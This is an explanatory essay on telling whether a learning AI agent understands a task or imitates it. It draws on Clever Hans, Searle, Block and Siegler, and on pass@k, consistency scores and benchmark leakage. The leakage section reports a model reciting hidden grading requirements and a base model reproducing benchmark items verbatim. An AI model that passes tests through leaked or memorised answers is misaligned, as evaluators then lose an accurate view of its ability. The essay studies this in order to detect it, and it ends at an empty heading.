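# Testing whether a learning AI agent understands or imitates when its performance is inconsistent

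## What it means to understand a task, and why inconsistent agents are hard to judge

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal, such as winning a game or repairing software, by taking actions and reacting to the results. Many agents learn, and many perform inconsistently. The same agent may solve a problem that defeats most people and then fail one that looks trivial, or solve a task in the morning and fail the identical task in the afternoon. Anyone deciding whether to rely on an agent needs to know whether it succeeds because it understands how the task works or because it is repeating something that happened to fit.

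### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten of Berlin, who spent four years teaching him using elementary school methods. By 1904 Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof. He appeared to add, read German, tell the time, give the day of the week for any date and pick out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. But he would get the simplest questions wrong and a moment later solve some of the hardest. His admirers attributed this inconsistency to stubbornness. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen, including a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, watched for tricks and found none, but left open whether the horse could think.

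Stumpf and two colleagues investigated it in the weeks before 9 December 1904. One of them, Oskar Pfungst, did most of the questioning. Pfungst writes in *Clever Hans* that he first befriended the horse until Hans answered him as readily as he answered his owner. He then compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. To test reading, for instance, the experimenters held up a numeral that the horse could see and they could not. They alternated the two kinds of trial so that nobody could blame a bad result on a tired horse or a strange setting.

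Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the numeral, but in 8% of 49 when he didn't. In one series, Hans tapped fourteen times for an 8 when von Osten didn't know the card, and eight times once he did. The results for sums were similar. Von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total, and he got 3 of 31 right. When they repeated each test immediately after telling each other the numbers, he got 29 of 31 right.

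So the answers came from the people. To find out how, Pfungst put large blinders on the horse and asked him to tap numbers that the questioner knew. Hans was right in 2 of the 35 tests (6%) where he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 where he could. An earlier set of blinders had been too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could be sure whether he had looked around the edge. He got 72% of those right. Counting them as tests where he could not see the questioner would have made his score on such tests a little over half, and Pfungst notes that several observers had made this mistake.

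Hans was responding to tiny movements by his questioners. After asking for a number, a questioner bent forward slightly without meaning to, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Years of getting carrots and bread for correct answers had taught him to watch for that jerk. Reading these movements was a remarkable skill, but a different one from the skill everyone had credited him with.

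### Understanding, imitation, competence, performance

As a working definition for testing, an agent understands a task if it succeeds because it has grasped the task's rule or structure, so that its success carries over to new cases the rule covers. It imitates if it succeeds by reproducing answers, actions or surface patterns it has met before, without grasping the rule. A tester can't tell from a single correct answer whether the agent understood or imitated.

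Hans's behavior counts as imitation, because he had learned to stop tapping when the questioner's head went up. That cue is a shortcut, meaning that it accompanies the right answer in training or testing but is not the reason the answer is right. The head went up at seven because the questioner had added four and three, so Hans could stop at the right number without taking in either of the numbers being added.

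Philosophers also distinguish understanding from knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a person can know that it is raining while knowing very little else about rain, whereas understanding typically means seeing how things connect. The same entry reports the philosopher Henk de Regt's point that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Observers can be misled by a similar feeling, as the visitors to von Osten's courtyard were, because a clever move gives them a strong sense that the agent understood what it was doing.

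A second pair of terms deals with unreliability. Competence is what an agent is able to do, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* draws a similar but more precise distinction between a disposition and a capacity. A disposition is, roughly, a list of conditionals of the form "if input *i* occurs, output *o* follows". A capacity adds a condition about the system's internal state, giving "if the system is in state *s* and input *i* occurs, output *o* follows". For a person, *s* includes wanting to answer and not being paralysed. For a language model, *s* might include the contents of its notes, how much working-out it has room for, and which of several likely next words the software picked, since these systems usually choose their words partly at random. An agent that succeeds in some runs (a run is one attempt at one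 task) and not in others may have a competence that depends on an *s* nobody has yet identified, or its successes may have been luck.

### Two kinds of learning agent

What counts as "met before" depends on how the agent learns. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Some agents learn by changing their weights over many rounds of training, often by trial and error with a reward for success, much as Hans learned with carrots as the reward. The way an agent reaches a right answer can change during this training. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) recounts the case of a small network that learned modular addition, in which the count starts over at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. At first the network seemed only to memorise its table of examples. After a researcher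 left it training over a vacation, it could do sums it had never seen. Its answers to the memorised examples could not have revealed the change.

Other agents learn within a task while their weights stay fixed. A language-model agent reads instructions, a few worked demonstrations or an error message, and then acts differently because that text is now part of its input. It loses what it learned once the text is no longer there.

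An agent of this second sort may copy the demonstration it saw a minute ago or reproduce something from its training text, and an evaluator has to rule out both. But the evaluator can repeatedly restart the agent from exactly the same state, with one instruction removed or changed. Doing this with an agent whose weights change requires a copy saved before it learned. Many current systems learn in both ways, first in training and then during use.

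### What would count as evidence

Some philosophers hold that correct behaviour can never show that a machine understands. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, discusses a program that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying had eaten it. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rulebook in English for matching some symbols to others by their shapes. He gets so good at following the rules that his answers to questions about Chinese stories are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same rules does not understand Chinese either, since it has nothing that he lacks.

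The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not know what any of the symbols meant. Defenders of the reply can say that this begs the question, because a second system that does understand might be running inside the man without his knowledge. Searle finds that incredible, and both sides have little except intuition left to support their positions.

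Searle thinks a machine could understand, and he considers brains to be such machines. He would accept evidence that a device has causal powers equal to the brain's, but neither a perfect score nor a close reading of the program provides it. An evaluator therefore can't run any test on software that would answer his question, which is whether the symbols mean anything to the system. But Searle's room can answer new questions about new stories, so whoever wrote the rulebook must have captured something of how such stories go. The evaluator's working question is how far that extends, which can be tested without settling Searle's question.

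Block's argument bears more directly on testing. He imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. A machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints its next line. It could converse about anything for an hour, but in Block's phrase it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. Block asks that the inner process have a certain richness, perhaps the application of abstract principles of problem solving and learning, but he does not require it to resemble a human one. He admits that he cannot say much more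 about what the richness is.

Block's machine could hardly exist. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation takes a hundred of them, the machine's list would need (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that logical possibility is enough, because he is making a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. That is a fair philosophical reply, but evaluators test agents that have to fit on real hardware. No such agent can have stored an answer to every case, so success on enough new and varied cases becomes hard to explain by storage alone. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami disagrees with Block and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

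A view more hopeful about behavioural evidence treats understanding as a cluster of abilities. On the philosopher Alison Hills's account, someone who understands why something is so has the relationship between the fact and its reason under their control. They can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, draw the conclusion when told the reason, and draw the matching conclusion in a similar case. Exercising these abilities is the evidence of understanding. Someone who has only memorised an explanation can recite it but will fail on the similar case. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, reports wide agreement that abilities of this kind make up understanding why, though she denies that they amount to practical know-how. The dispute matters little for testing, because both sides would look for the same abilities. A harder problem is that testers cannot assume these abilities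 occur together in a machine, as they tend to in people, where one is fair evidence of the rest.

Queloz and Beckmann define understanding by the system's internal organisation. They say a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning parts of the network whose states and steps mirror the structure of the subject closely enough to give correct answers across some range of cases. The case at hand must call up that circuitry correctly, and the circuitry must control what the model does. It may consist of several rough mechanisms that reach the right answer jointly, and different cases may draw on different combinations.

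This partly fills the gap that Block left, without requiring something like a brain, as Searle does. Queloz and Beckmann want evaluators to look inside the network, find the mechanism and show that it drives the output. They treat behaviour on new or reworded cases as a hint. But most of their examples come from fairly small models, and they grant that the largest ones are too complex to reverse-engineer in full, so for those an evaluator often has little beyond the behavioural hints.

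Finally, some researchers would avoid the word "understanding" for machines altogether. A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through layers of arithmetic and returns a probability for each possible next word. On this view, that description is complete without any mention of understanding, so no test result could justify the word, and test scores should be reported only as statistics about outputs.

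Queloz and Beckmann reply with the example of a doctor who must decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis of a puzzling case. Describing the model's work as arithmetic doesn't help her, because that description fits a good diagnosis and a ludicrous one equally well. A score of 95% on a medical benchmark doesn't settle it either, because the model may have reached it through shortcuts. She could check how the model did on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what is causing the disease, which is what she wants to learn. So she has to ask whether the model's pattern-matching follows the causes of the illness or only the words that tend to appear with it, which amounts to asking whether the model understands or parrots.

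The reply shows that she needs the distinction, but it gives less reason to think she needs the word "understanding". A sceptic who worries about the word's human overtones can go on saying "structure-tracking pattern-matching", but would still have to run the same tests.

### Depth and hold

Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of an agent's understanding from its hold, a distinction that explains much of why inconsistent agents are hard to judge. Depth is how accurate and general the agent's grasp is. Hold is how reliably that grasp governs what the agent does.

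Two French drivers, Anne and Paul, are on holiday in Britain. Anne knows that everyone keeps left, and therefore that the nearest traffic at a junction will come from her right, but when she is tired she falls back on old habit. Paul always keeps left, but he has never realised that the rule changes where he should look. Anne understands the rule more deeply than Paul, but her understanding guides her driving less reliably. Both drive for hours without a mistake. Then each glances left at a junction and pulls out in front of a car coming from the right. A passenger who saw only that mistake could not tell whether the driver needed a rest, like Anne, or an explanation of the rule, like Paul.

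The same thing happens with scores. Suppose one agent has a rule that covers every case but acts on it only 80% of the time, while another has a rule that covers 80% of cases and always acts on it. If both fail whenever they lack a rule for the case or don't act on it, each agent's expected score is the product of the two figures, 0.8, and we can't tell from that score which factor fell short. Repeating the same cases helps somewhat, because the second agent will keep failing the same ones. It doesn't help if the first agent's lapses have a regular trigger, as Anne's tiredness might if she always reached the same roundabout at the end of the day. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that only inspecting the mechanism can separate the factors. They are right that no single score can, but their conclusion seems a little too strong, given that they accept well-chosen behavioural tests as partial evidence.

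A single episode doesn't settle whether an agent understands a task. The agent may succeed through a shortcut, memorization or a lucky guess. It may also fail despite having a sound mechanism, because that mechanism wasn't used, misinterpreted the case, was overridden by a cruder one or ran out of computing resources.

A weak hold on a task can also be used as an excuse, as it was by von Osten's circle. They held that Hans could do the sums but was moody. Moods would have caused mistakes whether or not the questioner knew the answer, but Hans made almost all of his mistakes when the questioner didn't know it. His admirers replied that the horse sensed a questioner's ignorance, lost respect for him and played the fool. This explanation predicts the pattern Pfungst found with the numerals, but not the result with the blinders. In those trials the questioner knew the number, stood beside Hans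 and spoke to him, and Hans still got 33 of 35 wrong.

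## Stating the claim and its rival explanations before testing

Von Osten's circle explained Hans's mistakes after seeing them, so they could always find an explanation. An evaluator can avoid this by writing down, before any test, what the claim of understanding and each rival explanation predict. A test is worth running only if those predictions differ.

### From a claim to predictions

The claim "the agent understands our filing rule" can't be tested until someone states the rule and which cases it covers. Suppose a company shows an office agent a recording of a clerk filing five invoices. The clerk puts those over $500 in a folder called Review and the rest in one called Paid. The three large invoices are first, third and fifth in the pile, and all are overdue and from the supplier Acme. The two small ones are from Birch and not yet due. The agent then files the same five invoices correctly.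 Stated in full, the claim is that the agent will put any invoice over $500 in Review and any other invoice in Paid, regardless of its supplier, due date or position in the pile.

Five other explanations fit the agent's success just as well:

- A memorised answer. The agent met these very invoices, with their folders, in its training data. It should do no better than a guesser on any others.
- A shortcut. The agent sorts by supplier, so it should put an $800 invoice from Birch in Paid and a $60 one from Acme in Review.
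- Repetition of the demonstration. The agent puts the first, third and fifth invoices in Review whatever they are, so shuffling the pile should produce mistakes.
- The familiar version of the problem. Perhaps most offices review overdue invoices, not large ones, and the agent does what most offices do. Its mistakes should be right answers to that more common task.
- Luck. With two folders, a guesser files all five correctly one time in 32, and its mistakes should follow no pattern.

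An $800 invoice from Birch, second in the pile and not yet due, is a good test. The supplier shortcut, repetition and the familiar version all predict Paid, and only understanding firmly predicts Review. But if the agent chooses Paid, the evaluator won't know why. A $60 invoice from Acme in the same position helps, because only the supplier shortcut firmly predicts Review there. The evaluator needs a set of cases for which each explanation predicts a different pattern of answers.

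### The rivals in recent tests

A well-known riddle has a cowboy ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday. (Friday is his horse.) In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the last word to Monday, which removes the trick, and altered 29 other riddles in the same way. Before testing, they set out the rival predictions. A model that relies on how a question looks should give a trick answer to both versions, while one that relies on the content should answer the altered version literally. Nine language models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones right, while a hundred adults got 50.5% and 80.5%. None of the models used an extended-reasoning mode, in which a model works at length before it answers, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still usually got the altered riddles right.

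The researchers also checked for memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to answer that riddle correctly and to get the altered version wrong. A general weakness at riddles would have lowered both scores, so the opposite effects suggest recall. Exams written for people seldom guard against this, because no person has read as much text as these models.

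Their plan allowed one correct answer per item, but some genuine riddles also had sensible literal answers. They accepted those answers, reported the scores with and without them, and found the same result. This is a reasonable way to handle a badly drafted prediction.

The particular wrong answer an agent gives can be more informative than the fact that it is wrong. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and the contestant does better to switch to the remaining door. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a variant in which staying is right, and several models still answered "switch". *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrites mathematics problems so that they ask for a different quantity. On one of these, a model correctly worked out the new answer, −1, but then reasoned that a number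 of feet cannot be negative and gave 20, the answer to the original problem. This is much stronger evidence that the model remembered the original problem than an arbitrary wrong number would have been. The model also failed because it didn't keep to its correct answer, not because it couldn't do the new calculation.

*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents were repeating what they had been shown. The researchers invented rules for computer tasks, such as an unusual filing convention, and showed agents each rule on video. On 13 tasks, they compared runs that restored the situation in the video with runs on new data. Four weaker models succeeded in 84.6% of the restored runs and 46.2% of the new ones. When the researchers gave the rule as text instead, success was about the same in both, so the new data had not made the tasks harder. The weaker models had mostly been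 repeating what they saw. The two strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, fell only from 100% to about 88%. To estimate how much luck could explain, the researchers also ran three models without any rule. These models succeeded in at most 8.1% of runs, when a guess happened to match some cue on the screen.

Shortcuts are harder to identify. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) studied tests of whether a system can tell which words refer to the same thing, such as a name and a later "he". He found that language models did well on the standard tests but often failed after slight changes that he would expect a person to handle. Such a drop suggests that the scores depended on something other than the rule, but it doesn't show what. To find out, the evaluator has to guess the shortcut and predict the mistakes it would cause.

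### Siegler's rule assessment

The psychologist Robert Siegler developed a way to do this with children in 1976. His task used a balance scale with evenly spaced pegs on each side and equal weights to hang on them. A pin held the beam still, and the child predicted which side, if either, would go down when someone pulled out the pin. To be right every time, a child has to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the middle and compare the two products.

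As Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007), in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, describe it, Siegler began by interviewing children about how they solved such problems, and drew up four rules:

- Rule I: look only at the number of weights.
- Rule II: look at distance as well, but only when the weights are equal.
- Rule III: always look at both, and guess when they point to different sides.
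- Rule IV: multiply.

He then designed types of problem on which these rules give different answers and worked out what each rule predicts for each type. A test has about 25 problems, several of each type. The experimenter assigns each child to the rule whose predictions best fit the child's answers, allowing for a few slips, so the child doesn't have to explain anything.

Later researchers found that many older children add weight and distance instead of multiplying them, and the table includes that rule. The problems in the table are invented but follow the types listed in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015).

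| Left side / right side | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Addition | Rule IV (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weights on peg 2 / 2 on peg 2 | left | left | left | left | left |
| 3 on peg 4 / 3 on peg 2 | balance | left | left | left | left |
| 3 on peg 2 / 1 on peg 4 | left | left | guess | balance | left |
| 5 on peg 1 / 2 on peg 3 | left | left | guess | left | right |
| 4 on peg 1 / 2 on peg 2 | left | left | guess | left | balance |

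On a test with equal numbers of these five problems, a child using Rule I and a child who adds would both score 40%. Children using Rule II and Rule III would both average 60%. The strategies in each pair produce different patterns of answers, but total scores don't show the difference. Knowing more can also lower a score. On the problem with three weights on peg 2 against one on peg 4, children who ignore distance are always right, while Rule III users, who know that distance matters, guess and are right a third of the time.

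The method can miss a rule that nobody thought to list, as it did at first with addition. Hofman and colleagues add that it has no statistical account of error, so researchers must judge how many slips to allow. They prefer latent class analysis, which sorts children into groups by their answers, estimates how likely each answer is within each group, and tests how well the grouping fits. An unlisted rule can then show up as a separate group.

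A deeper objection matters more for neural networks than for children. Schapiro and McClelland argue in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* that a child can answer in line with a rule without having one. Their small neural network became sensitive to distance gradually, yet it reproduced nearly all of the seemingly abrupt change from Rule I to Rule II. They also point out that children more often answer as a more advanced rule predicts when the two products are far apart, whereas a strict rule would make every problem of a given type equally easy. Defenders of rules reply that this effect appears only when the difference is extreme. Hofman and colleagues found evidence for both views. Rules alone fitted best for 779 children who took a paper test, but for 808 who played an online version with time limits and rewards, the best model combined rules with the size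 of the difference.

An evaluator can adapt this test by varying the size of the difference within one type of problem. An agent that applies the $500 rule should handle invoices for $510 and $5,000 equally well. If it is reliable at $5,000 but unreliable at $510, it probably has only a rough sense that large invoices go in Review.

### When an agent mixes strategies

Assigning each child to one rule assumes that each child uses only one, which Siegler later found was often wrong. For 15 years psychologists had widely accepted that first and second graders add by counting up from the larger number, so that 3 + 6 becomes "6, 7, 8, 9". If so, the time they take should rise in step with the smaller number, and on average it did. But when Siegler also asked the children how they had solved each problem, as he describes in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, they reported five strategies in all,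 and most children reported at least three. They said they had counted up from the larger number on only 36% of trials. The smaller number accounted for 86% of the variation in solution times on those trials, but less than 40% for each of the other strategies. So the children's reports were broadly right, and the averages had pointed to a strategy that they used only about a third of the time.

An agent that passes six tasks in ten may likewise be switching between the correct rule and a shortcut. To find out, the evaluator should classify individual runs before classifying the agent, using which wrong answers it gave, the order of its actions and the time it took. The next step is to look for what triggers the switch. The children counted up from the larger number more often on 9 + 1, where it saves a lot of counting, than on 5 + 5. If the office agent sorts by amount in short piles and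 by supplier in long ones, it has grasped the rule but stops applying it to long piles.

### How much a result should count

Once each explanation has a prediction, the evaluator can say how strongly a result favours one over another. The measure is the likelihood ratio:

P(result | understanding) / P(result | imitation)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the agent understands, divided by its probability if the agent imitates. A ratio above 1 favours understanding, one below 1 favours imitation, and a ratio of exactly 1 favours neither.

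The following numbers are invented. Suppose that both kinds of agent pass a replay of the demonstrated task 90% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.9 = 1, so even a perfect record on replays is no evidence of understanding. Now suppose that on a new instance, meaning the same rule with fresh data, an imitator passes 30% of the time and an agent that understands but is unsteady passes 60%. A pass has a ratio of 0.6/0.3 = 2, and a failure has a ratio of 0.4/0.7 = 4/7. The ratios multiply for independent instances, so six passes and four failures give 2⁶ × (4/7)⁴, or about 6.8, which is fair evidence of understanding. Someone who had thought imitation four times as likely as understanding would now put the odds at about 1.7 to 1 in favour of understanding.

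The ratio depends heavily on the assumed pass rates. If the imitator passes 45% of new instances instead of 30%, the same ten results give a ratio of only about 1.6. This is a good reason to commit to the rates before the test, when nobody knows which figures would be convenient. Each rival explanation also needs its own rate, because an agent that sorts by supplier would pass nearly every new instance if nearly all large invoices came from Acme.

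Repeating one instance ten times does not provide the same evidence as testing ten different instances. Suppose the imitator passes 30% of the time because its shortcut always works on 30% of instances and never on the rest. Its chance of passing all ten repeats of a randomly chosen instance is then 0.3. If the understanding agent's lapses are random, its chance is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, so ten straight passes would favour imitation by about 50 to 1. An evaluator who treated the repeats as independent for both agents would count each pass as favouring understanding by 2 to 1 (0.6 against 0.3) and wrongly conclude that ten passes favour it by 1,024 to 1.

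Repeated runs still help measure how steady an agent is, if the analysis tracks which runs share an instance. Fascendini and colleagues put every question to every model ten times and collected 5,400 answers, but they had only 30 pairs of riddles. Their statistical model therefore includes a term for each pair.

### Leaked test material

The ratio of 2 holds only if the instance is new to the agent. If the instance was in the training data, an imitator may pass it as often as an agent that understands, and the ratio falls back towards 1.

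One precaution is to build the tasks privately. Liu and colleagues made all 30 software and robot environments and recorded all 630 demonstration videos themselves, but they have since published the dataset, so future models may train on it. Another is to hold back part of a test and compare scores on the published and unpublished parts, which should match if the parts are equally hard. A third is to use material newer than the training data. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) does this by measuring how well models predict recently published text. Recent material can still restate an old problem, and a search for matching words won't catch a paraphrase.

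Evaluators can also look for leakage directly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions and answers from the same test that were not in its input. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in one case copied the misspelling "examble".

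The researchers then rescored the models, marking every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first of the four to last. The others lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. ERNIE's drop of 16.6 points may overstate the inflation, because the model might have solved some of the leaked items anyway. For example, rescoring cut its result on one set of school mathematics problems from 91.21 to 17.21, and it can presumably solve more than 17% of such problems. The drop could also understate the inflation, because the researchers counted only exact copies and so will have missed any leaked paraphrases.

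For agents, the leaked material may be the hidden tests that grade their work. One task required a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but didn't specify a range for each voice. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. A model might guess conventional ranges, so a single match proves little. But while solving 63 tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden requirements on nine, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one.

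The same researchers ran Kimi K3.1 Pro on 89 programming tasks and on modified versions of them. Its success rate was 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the modified ones. This drop is weaker evidence of leakage than the recited test rules, because it would also occur if the model relied on a shortcut or if the modifications made the tasks harder.

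## Measuring how inconsistent the agent is

Suppose two office agents each file 50% of invoices correctly. The first gets the same half right every time, while the second gets each invoice right on about half of its attempts. An evaluator who runs each agent once on 100 invoices will see about 50 successes from each. The difference only appears when the evaluator runs the agents again on the same invoices.

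The first agent probably follows some procedure that works on only half the invoices, which suggests that its understanding is too shallow. It may be sorting by supplier, or it may have understood part of the rule or memorised some of the answers. The evaluator can look at what its successes have in common and test these explanations. The second agent's successes show no such pattern. With only two folders to choose from, it may be guessing, or it may know the rule but apply it only half the time.

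The difference also matters to anyone using the agent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund request on three of five attempts and denies it on the other two, so two customers in identical circumstances could get opposite answers. By contrast, if an agent always fails on the same kind of request, its owner can send those requests to a person.

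### Scores for repeated runs

Evaluators use two scores to tell these patterns apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. With four runs per invoice, the first agent scores 50% on both. The second scores 94% (1 − 0.5⁴) on pass@4 and 6% (0.5⁴) on pass^4.

An evaluator doesn't know an agent's true success rate on a task and has to estimate these scores from n runs, of which c succeeded:

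pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. If we draw k of the n recorded runs at random, the formulas give the probability that at least one is a success and the probability that all of them are.

If an agent succeeds in five of six runs, its pass@1 is the success rate, 5/6 or 0.83. For k = 4, there are 15 ways to draw four runs from the six. Every draw includes a success, because only one run failed, so pass@4 is 1. Five of the 15 draws leave out the failed run, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33.

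Counting draws gives an unbiased estimate. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power instead gives 0.48, but this method overestimates on average. For the agent that succeeds half the time, it would give an average estimate of 13% from six runs, when the true figure is 6%.

The table shows the scores for every possible result of six runs. The last column is a consistency score that the next part explains.

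| Successes in 6 runs | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neither pass@k nor pass^k measures understanding, because an agent can score well on either without it. An agent that picks one of two folders at random scores 94% on pass@4, and an agent that has memorised the answer to a task scores 100% on pass^k for that task. Together, the two scores show how much of an agent's failure is consistent and how much varies between attempts.

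Six runs can also misrepresent how consistent an agent is. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 53% chance of succeeding in all six and looking perfectly reliable. One that succeeds 20% of the time has a 26% chance of failing all six and looking incapable.

### A consistency score, and 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues wanted a score for consistency alone, so an agent that always fails a task scores as high as one that always succeeds. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the variance of the results is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task with five successes in six runs scores (10/6 − 1)², or 0.44. The agent's outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks. With enough runs, the first office agent would score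 1 and the second would score 0.

With few runs, the score is somewhat too high. An agent that flips a coin on every task will average 0.2 from five runs, because five flips never split evenly. (Readers also found a mistake in this calculation in an early preprint of the paper, so its consistency figures are best avoided.)

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each one five times on every task in two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so the team used only the other 26. Where a model allowed it, they set it to always choose the most likely next word. The remaining variation then came from sources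 such as rounding in the arithmetic and how busy the server was.

Accuracy rose steadily over those two years. Overall reliability, which combined consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models. From run to run, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA.

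Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Smaller models may also score well because an agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score, and weaker models fail this way more often. The researchers offer the same explanation for why some models were more consistent on harder tasks. A consistency score is therefore hard to interpret without the agent's accuracy.

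These results probably understate how inconsistent the agents are in practice, since many people run them with more randomness. The study also used only one harness (the software that feeds a model its observations and carries out its actions) per benchmark, and a different harness might have produced a different pattern.

### Scores for families of tasks

Repeating a task exactly doesn't test whether an agent can handle a slightly different version. In the same study, rewording the instructions lowered several models' accuracy on GAIA. To measure the effect of such changes, an evaluator can use a task family, which is a set of tasks that share the same logic but differ in wording, names, layout or data.

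Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, extend the two scores to families of four prompts:

family pass@k = 1 − (the product of 1 − pass@k over the four prompts)

family pass^k = the product of pass^k over the four prompts

With k = 4, family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 runs succeed, four on each of the four prompts. Even one failure can lower it sharply. Suppose a model gets three of the prompts right in all six runs and the fourth right in five of six. It has succeeded in 23 of 24 runs, or 96%, but its family pass^4 is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.33 = 0.33. If it fails once on each prompt, its success rate is still 83%, but its family pass^4 falls to about 0.01.

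Family pass@4 is lenient because one success in the 16 runs is enough. A model that always solves one prompt and never solves the other three scores 100%.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published a test that applies these scores to questions that look easy. It has 136 families of four prompts, 544 in all, and more than half of the prompts include an image. One prompt shows coloured lettering on a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another in the same family asks for the colour of every vowel in a phrase. The researchers ran 18 models six times on every prompt, for a total of 58,752 runs. The models had no tools and gave a single answer in each run, so the test covers the models that agents are built on rather than agents at work.

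The table gives results for five of the 18. The last column, which is not from the study, shows what family pass^4 would be if success on one prompt were independent of success on the others. This is pass^4 multiplied by itself four times.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 | Family pass^4 if prompts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 90.4% |
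| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 7.7% |

GPT-6.2 Astra did best and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite worst. Differences that look small on single runs become large when every run has to succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on pass@1 and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Much of this increase comes from compounding, since one failure in 16 runs is enough to fail a family.

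Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and about half from prompts it failed only sometimes. But the models vary widely. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 are 0.4 points apart, so it hardly varies from run to run, and nearly all its failures are on about 2% of the prompts, which it gets wrong almost every time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the two scores are 31 points apart. The split also depends on the number of runs, because with more runs the models would have succeeded on some of the prompts they failed all six times.

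A family pass@4 close to 100% is not enough to conclude, as Kelly and colleagues do, that the leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability. One success in 16 attempts shows that a model can solve something in the family, and with short answers it might be a lucky guess. Consistent failures are better evidence about ability, and they make up most of the best model's remaining failures.

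### A missing ability or a slip?

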